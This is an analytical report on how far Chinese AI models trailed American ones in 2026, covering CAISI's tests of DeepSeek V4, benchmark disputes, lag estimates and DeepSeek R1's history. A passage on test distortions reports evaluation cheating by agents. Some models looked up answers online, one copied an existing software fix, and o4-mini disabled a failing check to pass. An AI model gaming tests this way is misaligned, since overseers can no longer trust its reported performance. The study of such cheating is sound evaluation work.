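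These figures apply to single tasks and would be misleading for a whole benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 solved 46 percent of the puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent, well short of 93 percent. A benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, including some that both models solve and some that neither does, which brings their average scores closer together.

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's claims were more modest than its benchmark scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) places the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier in reasoning and slightly behind the best closed models on public agent benchmarks. An internal agent evaluation put it just below Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five months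 old. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree less than the two-month and eight-month figures suggest.

### The dispute over CAISI's tests

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the large difference in ratings to V4's poor results on three tests, and they see a problem with each. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 and extrapolated the rest. PortBench is private. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

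The table supports their claim that the gap comes mostly from the three disputed tests. On those tests, V4 averages 40.7 percent, compared with 56.3 for Opus 4.6 and 76 for GPT-5.5. On the other six, V4 averages 87.8 percent, compared with 87.2 for Opus 4.6 and 91.8 for GPT-5.5. The disputed tests make up a third of the nine that V4 took but carry half the weight, because domains are weighted equally and the cyber and abstract reasoning domains contain only one test each.

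The three tests may still be sound. Every leading model scores above 90 percent in mathematics, so those scores can't reveal much difference between them, and a real gap would have to show up on harder tests. Secrecy alone can't explain the result, because V4 trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on both CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an independent foundation. The gap on PortBench is similar. CAISI used the same ARC-AGI-2 scoring method for the American models. The extrapolated cyber score is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell how well the chosen subset represented the rest.

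CAISI's report addresses some of these points. It says CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand and so could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. CAISI also used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which shows that the model was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so the result is little evidence of whether CAISI's agent software got the best performance out of V4.

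Some of the distrust is political. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has an agenda and contrasts its widening gap with the fairly steady one on Artificial Analysis's index. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, announced that it showed "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published findings that suit Washington less well, which it would have had little reason to do if it simply wanted to show a large gap. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 it found that V4 was usually the cheaper one. Its July report on another Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), implied a lag of about six months.

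The cost comparison also has weaknesses. CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (a word fragment that models read or write), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. A model with a high price per token can still cost little per task if it uses few tokens, but the filter excluded any such model. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison omits the cost of failed attempts.

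CAISI left PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 out of the cost comparison, explaining that its method can't yet handle PortBench's continuous scores and that a technical problem spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2. These are reasonable explanations, but PortBench is one of the few tests in the set that resemble long agent work. V4's price advantage could be larger on PortBench because an agent sends much of the same text back to its model at every step, and DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price for repeated text.

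### What distorts tests of agents

Brand and Lambert object more broadly to how CAISI tests agents. It ran them all in the same simple scaffold, with a fixed allowance of tokens. Developers train their models to work in richer scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Brand and Lambert argue that a fair test would give each model the scaffold and prompts that suit it best. They add that simple scaffolds make it look impossible to move a whole application to another programming language, although Bun, a widely used programming tool, has already been moved this way, with a million lines of changes. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on PortBench, which suggests that even a simple scaffold can show a good deal of this skill. Brand thinks the gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

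Researchers can use a standard scaffold to find out which model is better under equal conditions. Tests with each model's preferred scaffold show customers which agent will do more work, but they measure the model and the scaffold together. Z.ai tested *GLM-5.3* inside Claude Code on one cyber benchmark, so even a Chinese developer's published score can depend partly on American software. Small changes in the set-up also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai when it gave GLM-5.2 its mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, which is more than most of the differences between the leading models' mathematics scores.

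Token budgets are another hidden choice. For PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per task. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every input token it processes, including repeats, adds 0.02. If an agent writes 300,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones, and processes 20 million input tokens in total because each step sends the history again, it uses 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens, which is within the budget. An agent that wrote twice as much, with the same input, would need 1,115,000 and run out before it finished, even if it was on course to solve the task.

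A fixed token budget favours concise models. scaling01 considers Kimi K3's reasoning less efficient than that of the American models, which would put it at a disadvantage under such a budget. A dollar budget would favour models with low prices, including many Chinese ones. Both budgets are defensible, but they measure different things, so a model's ranking could depend on which one is used.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering answers. In 2025, critics accused Meta of this over its Llama 4 model, and Meta disputed the accusation. Held-out tests are the best protection, and a model that does much worse on them than on public tests may have been trained on the public ones. But the held-out tests may also be harder or cover different skills, so V4's weak results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2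 do not prove that DeepSeek trained it on public tests.

Agents can also find the answers during the test. In a study published at the end of 2025, CAISI used a language model to search the records of its past agent tests for cheating, and people checked the successful cases. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from old hacking competitions, and solutions to many of the challenges are online. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved three challenges by looking up the answer, and its o3 solved one that way. On SWE-Bench Verified, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software it was meant to fix and read how someone else had fixed the fault.

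Other agents fooled the automatic marking. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to stop a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. On five of 498 software tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the fault, in one case by disabling the check that was failing.

All the models that CAISI caught cheating successfully were American. It found no successful cases among DeepSeek's models in the tests of this kind that they took, although Chinese models also tried to cheat and failed. If anything, cheating made the American lead look larger than it was. The effect was small because successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, but these were models from 2025 and earlier. More capable agents are also better at searching, and the two that found Cybench answers online were among the most capable in the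 study.

Cutting off the internet completely is hard because agents often need it to install software. For some of its tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai let the agent reach only a short list of sites that supply basic tools. Agents can also find answers without the internet, as they did when CAISI left a Cybench answer in a configuration file they could open.

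## How far behind are Chinese models, in general and as agents?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American frontier on the most up-to-date measure. Other estimates published that year go as high as ten months. The longer ones mostly cover older models or use harder tests. They also tend to show a wider gap in work done by agents, but exceptions make it hard to say why.

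### Estimates published in 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its data end in December 2025.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in the spring, measured the time between a closed model first passing a given benchmark score and an open-weight model passing the same score. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, the latest gaps were four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference from July 2024 onwards. The method tends to give long lags because a strong open-weight release after a period with few advances also passes some scores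 that closed models reached much earlier. Kimi K2.5 passed one score about ten months after a closed model did, although Kimi K2.5 as a whole was not that far behind.

scaling01's figures for Kimi K3 depend on two estimated scores. Epoch AI had not yet rated the model, so the blogger calculated a provisional ECI score of 155.5 from the results available, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview is a conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index. The 11-month forecast for matching Mythos Preview uses the trend for Chinese models as a group, while Moonshot's and Z.ai's individual trends are steeper and give a little under nine months.

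Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measures the gap in percent and says it fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

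| Date | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI scores since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Time between closed and open models passing the same score | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| July 2026 | CAISI | IRT rating of GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
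| July 2026 | scaling01 | Estimated ECI score of Kimi K3 | Backward-looking lag 4.4–5.3 months; forward-looking lag to Mythos Preview about 9–11 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Curve fitted to the length of tasks that agents can finish | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Percentage difference in performance | About 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year |
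| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, up from 64 when the weights came out |

The percentages are the least useful entries, because China Daily's article does not name the test behind them and any percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points and the leading American model 58. That would be a gap of 21 percent, whereas Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, published within weeks of those scores, was 3 percent.

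The choice of test can substantially change the estimated lag, even for a single model. Raschka put Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights were released, while scaling01's range for the same model works out to roughly 133 to 161 days.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the index that changed

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. That day, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put its score at 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. The American developers seem to have pulled away in the meantime.

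The test had changed. The score of 55 came from version 4.3.2 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The firm announced version 5 as its replacement on 27 October, and K3.1 Pro already had 46 points in that announcement, against 58 for Opus 5.5. The gap grew from three points to 12 in four days, without a new release from either company. EconoTimes does not name the version it used, but its scores match only version 5.

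Based on the published scores, most of the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro comes from four tests that are new to the index or harder versions of old ones. Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out research tasks at a command line, makes up 15 percent of the new index. Opus 5.5 scored 59 percent on it and K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent, which accounts for about 3.8 points of the gap. HLE-Diamond, an exam of very hard questions from many fields, makes up 10 percent of the index, and the models' scores of 68 and 37 percent add another 3.1 points. A set of 40 physics problems adds 1.6. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent and the best open-weight model scored 28 percent, so K3.1 Pro must have lost at least 2.7 index points there.

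Version 5 is probably the better guide to what the models can do, because tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of it and it leaves more room at the top of the scale. But a buyer should not give the 12-point gap too much weight. Opus 5.5 scores from 35 to 58 depending on how much reasoning the user pays for, and K3.1 Pro's 46 is in the middle of that range. The top setting for Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much per task as the lowest.

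Release dates do affect Raschka's figures, which use a separate index designed to stay comparable over time. On that index, K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Counting from that date, the lag was 52 days to Moonshot's launch of the model, 64 days to its publication of the weights and 93 days to 3 December. EconoTimes wrote in its headline that K3.1 Pro reached the American level "within 93 days", but it had done so by day 52.

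Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 in November did not change this backward-looking lag, but it opened a 31-point gap on the Progress Index, where Fable 5.2 scored 368 and K3.1 Pro scored 337.

### Are Chinese models further behind as agents?

Many Chinese observers think Chinese models are further behind as agents than they are in general. Huang Ping, a commentator on technology and geopolitics, argued in July that the gap between models was closing while the gap between agents was growing (黄 (2026), in *中美AI差距仍在扩大，但这是一场中国不能出局的淘汰赛*). Huang's main evidence was expert users' reactions to Claude Fable 5, including Huang's own. The article appeared eight days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker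 in demanding reasoning and tool use.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, fit this view well. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
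| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Average of three mathematics tests | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 |

In mathematics, less than two points separate the four models. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and 38 behind Mythos Preview, and well below even Opus 4.6. It did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 43.8, although GLM-5.2 had a much stronger reputation for coding. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that it was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. Z.ai placed its agentic coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was only 19 days old at the time. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

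A fault in how CAISI ran the model is an unlikely explanation. CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to use, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two short tests. The complaint that CAISI's simple scaffold holds agents back is harder to rule out.

Moonshot's results are harder to reconcile with Huang's argument. The company published 35 benchmark scores for Kimi K3, including 12 for agent tasks and eight for coding. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which results to publish, and the blogger scaling01 points out that Moonshot's list had no tests of long documents, hacking or serious mathematics. But the blogger, who thinks China is well behind overall, accepts that K3's coding was about as good as that of the leading American models. K3 did badly in hard mathematics, trailing GPT-5.2 Pro,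 a model seven months older, on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems.

Independent testers also found K3 strong as an agent. AA-Briefcase gives agents realistic office work, such as producing a spreadsheet from thousands of input files, and all its tasks are private. K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, just behind Fable 5's 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). If those ratings work like Arena's, Fable 5 would win only about 54 percent of head-to-head comparisons. But K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

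K3.1 Pro has a similar profile. According to Willison, Moonshot's own benchmarks show it roughly level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis measured it at 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on coding and other command-line work. That was the highest score of any model and slightly above the 65.7 percent Moonshot had reported, so Moonshot did not exaggerate, at least on this test.

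### Long, private or simply hard?

On average, the gap is wider on long private tasks than on short public ones. GLM-5.2's results on PortBench and in mathematics show this most clearly, and the LessWrong analysis found almost twice the lag on private benchmarks as on public ones. The analysis suggests that developers of open models may be failing to filter test questions out of their training data, training towards the tests, or both.

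Some of that difference may come from the way testers run the models. Testers with private benchmarks often run Chinese models through other hosting companies to avoid sending their questions to the developer's own servers, and these hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse. Two of the private benchmarks may also overstate the ability of closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and programming interfaces have partly exposed the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both problems would make the measured gap too large.

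Some results also don't fit neatly into the four-way comparison of long, short, public and private tests. AA-Briefcase is long and private, yet K3 nearly got the top score. HLE-Diamond consists of exam questions, yet K3.1 Pro scored barely half as much as Opus 5.5. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode, the physics problems and a knowledge test with private questions make up 55 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, so only a test worth another 5 percent would bring the private share to 60. HLE-Diamond is worth 10 percent and Terminal-Bench-Science 15, so both appear to be public. Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on these two tests.

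A test's difficulty explains these results better than its length or secrecy alone. The mathematics tests are too easy to show much of a gap. Long agent tasks are often hard, and testers tend to keep their hardest questions private, so difficulty, length and secrecy usually occur together. Training on similar tasks probably matters too. Chinese models are strongest at command-line coding, which is easy to train for because the results are easy to check automatically. If such training matters, a Chinese agent could be as good as an American one at routine software work and much weaker on an unfamiliar research problem.

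### Time horizons

METR measures agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete. An agent with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human expert an hour.

The time-horizon measurements for Chinese models are old. After testing six DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR judged the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 to be about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, according to a comment on the LessWrong analysis. That matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight and a half months earlier.

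Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 less than three weeks after Kimi K2 Thinking came out. Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Going from Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes to five hours takes about 2.4 doublings. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace a Chinese model would need more than 14 months to reach Opus 4.5's level. scaling01 estimates that horizons have recently doubled about every four months, which would shorten the time needed to nine or ten months.

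According to *louismegatron's shortform*, METR's revised set of tasks had produced no results for Chinese models by the spring of 2026. If that was still true in September, Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, which uses METR's data, rests on very few Chinese results. METR is also running short of long tasks. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were still getting harder to measure.

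louismegatron argues that a cheap Chinese model can make up for a shorter horizon by trying twice. If it solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, two attempts give 51 percent.

That works when software can check the result, as with the invoicing program and its 200 tests. Someone who wants a market analysis has to read both versions and judge which is right. Repeated attempts also help less if the model keeps failing for the same reason. A second attempt would raise the success rate from 50 to 75 percent for a model with an even chance on each attempt at every task, but would add nothing for a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others.

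### Unreleased models on both sides

According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview, though perhaps not the final one, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public first got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index when it came out in October. Moonshot was therefore about four and a half months behind, measured from Fable 5's public release, or about eight months behind, measured from when Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview.

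Chinese developers also keep finished models in-house before release, so the public lag differs from the real one only by the difference between the two delays. If an American company holds a model for three months and a Chinese company holds its own for one, a public lag of three months means a real lag of five. If both wait equally long, the public figure is right. scaling01 thinks American developers test for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to their delay.

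Little is known about the Chinese delay. In December, EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three release tiers by how they compare with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier. If the document is genuine, DeepSeek is at least planning for a model it might not release freely.

In July, scaling01 also argued that Kimi K3 seemed close to the frontier only because American companies were holding back, and predicted that nobody would talk of China catching up once those companies released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and K3.1 Pro matched it on the Progress Index within eight weeks. GPT-6 Astra gives the prediction more support. It scored 11 points more than K3.1 Pro on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's other index, although it had scored two points less on version 4.3.2.

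### Closing, steady or widening?

Raschka's release-day lags are the simplest evidence that the gap is closing. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Lambert judged that K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five (Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation*). If the Progress Index is a fair guide, K3.1 Pro then beat even the blogger scaling01's forecast for Moonshot alone. It reached Mythos Preview's level six and a half months after that model's announcement, and the forecast was seven to ten and a half months.

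SemiAnalysis sees a cycle in which an American laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that in each era, open models matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. That pattern rests on only two comparisons. The times are also only for matching an era's first closed model, and by then the leader has usually released a better one.

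Lags measured on release day can also make a steady gap look smaller than it is. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). If it did, and no other Chinese model overtook K3, the lag grew from 95 days to 195 by 4 November, when the release of K3.1 Pro's weights cut it to 64. The lag would then have averaged 145 days over that period, or nearly five months, which is shorter than Epoch AI's seven-month average, but by much less than the 64-day figure suggests.

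The LessWrong analysis supports the view that the gap is widening. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had since grown on both public and private benchmarks. But the analysis predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it doesn't cover what happened after the spring. In scaling01's trends from July, American labs were also improving faster. Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot.

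Anthropic may have sped up further because it uses its own models for research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of the company found capabilities had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

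When the leading models improve faster, the gap can shrink when measured in months but grow when measured in capability. Suppose the leader gains 12 points a year and the follower is seven months behind, which puts it seven points behind. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower cuts its lag to four months, the difference grows to eight points. Something like this may have happened in 2026. The gap in time was probably shorter at the end of the year than at the start, since even a five-month average for the autumn would be below Epoch AI's figure. There is no good evidence that the gap in capability shrank, and the results on the hardest tests suggest that it did not.

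Chinese developers also have to keep releasing models to stay this close. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but might not appear until 2027 because of American limits on advanced computing.

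## How did DeepSeek and later surprise releases change beliefs about the lead?

Between 2022 and 2026, common estimates of the American lead fell from years to weeks. The measured lead changed much less, staying between four and 14 months in Epoch AI's data from 2023 to the end of 2025. Beliefs changed suddenly when a Chinese release surprised people, often from one error to the opposite one.

### A lead of years

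When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, weeks after Washington imposed its first export controls on advanced AI chips, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead of China (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo put the lead at a couple of years and added, "No way are we gonna let them catch up" (Breaking Defense, 2023). She was asking Congress for more money to enforce the controls, so she had a reason to stress both the lead and the danger of losing it.

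The export controls had a loophole from the start. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that the October 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017, because they thought Nvidia would need years to design a new one that stayed under one of the limits. Instead, Nvidia altered A100 chips it had already made, blowing tiny electrical fuses to slow the data connection without reducing processing power. It sold these in China as the A800, and a lightly re-engineered version of the newer H100 as the H800.

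Officials knew by December 2022 that the policy was not working, but they did not ban the two chips until October 2023. In the year between the two sets of rules, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of those sales were for AI.

DeepSeek started in 2023 with more hardware than most Chinese companies had. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022 for its trading research. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them large technology firms. DeepSeek's first models drew little notice abroad. According to CSIS, few people in the West except obsessive followers of AI had heard of the company even in the autumn of 2024.

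### V3 and R1

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose chat model, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described its performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models.

R1, a reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview in September 2024 but had not published its method. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

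The method is fairly simple. DeepSeek began with V3's pretrained base and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers software can check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and each attempt earned a reward (r) for a correct final answer. There was also a reward for correct formatting, which can be ignored here. The training program then calculated how each attempt compared with the other 15:

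A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

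DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, without worked solutions written by people. Its average score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in them rose five- to sevenfold as it began to check and revise its work. But R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added examples of readable reasoning, training on general writing, and a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety.

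The same kind of training can improve agents too, because a program can check whether a repair to software works.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The most quoted training cost figure for R1 was for V3, an earlier model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the total hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
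| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero and R1, starting from V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek did not pay this rent, since it trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. Its V3 report says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also leaves out salaries. SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone, nearly 300 times that figure. The estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and it isn't the cost of V3 either, because the servers would have been used for plenty of other work.

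The smaller number is credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that training a model of V3's size should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The result was still impressive. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, had taken 30.84 million hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3.

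The confusion began when people compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make V3 perhaps four to nine times cheaper. He argued that this was normal because, by his calculation, which Data Center Dynamics quotes, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out some months after the American models, and he counted its somewhat weaker performance as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be "on trend".

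Amodei runs a competitor and was campaigning for stricter export controls, so his figures need checking. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, or a 2.8-fold reduction per year. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate of threefold per year. Even at these slower rates, V3 would be only a little ahead of the trend.

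### The fall in Nvidia's shares

R1 appeared on the day of President Trump's second inauguration and received little attention at first, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says DeepSeek's AI should be 'wake-up call' for US industry*. The following weekend, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 percent to $118.50. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that this was the largest one-day loss in market value in history. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, and Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10 percent.

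The timing suggests that investors were reacting more to the attention DeepSeek was getting than to its technology. V3's training cost had been public for about a month and R1's weights for a week, and the main news that weekend was the popularity of DeepSeek's app.

Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models were cheap to train, demand for Nvidia's chips would fall. This assumes that developers would keep the savings. Amodei expected them to spend the money on training smarter models, and CSIS agreed that American laboratories were already doing so. Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered by the time CSIS published its paper. The $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 shows that efficient models did not end the demand for compute.

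The Trump administration was as unprepared for DeepSeek as Wall Street was. Meyer (2025) judged that DeepSeek had apparently blindsided the administration, which had announced a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme only days before. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) reports that he also saw a cheaper way of building AI as "a positive".

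### From complacency to panic

R1 disproved the belief that the United States led China by years. Raschka later estimated that R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release. Counting back 130 days gives 12 September 2024, which fits the release of o1-preview that month. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. The two estimates are compatible because R1 was a reasoning model and V3 was not, and DeepSeek caught up faster on reasoning models, which were newer.

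A gap of 130 days was not unusually small for an open-weight model. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it in 2024, and that release did not cause a sell-off in Nvidia shares. People were surprised that a Chinese laboratory had built R1, with a technical team trained almost entirely in China. CSIS argues that neither the model's quality nor its cost was surprising.

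R1 also showed that export controls had not stopped Chinese AI progress, but people disagreed about why. RAND blamed slow rules with loopholes. If officials had closed the H800 loophole sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on Nvidia's H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that even the best hardware controls cannot completely stop progress, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Both can be right, since controls can slow a developer down without stopping it. Liang said that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been, which suggests the controls had some effect.

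The opposite beliefs that spread after R1, including that China had drawn level, were not much more accurate. CAISI later tested R1 alongside newer models. R1 scored 87.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, close to GPT-5's 89.8. But it scored 25.4 percent against GPT-5's 63 on repairing software, and 16.7 percent against 73.5 on a set of hacking challenges. GPT-5 came out more than half a year after R1, so these differences exaggerate the American lead of January 2025. Still, R1 nearly matched GPT-5 on exam questions. This suggests that R1 was much weaker as an agent than as a chatbot, which most people who downloaded the app would have had no way to notice.

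Another belief was that compute no longer mattered. RAND replied that a company with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train a better model, and can run more experiments to find the next method. It added that if scarcity produced better AI, poor start-ups would lead the field. This is a good argument against the idea that export controls help China overall, but the controls may still have pushed DeepSeek to look harder for savings.

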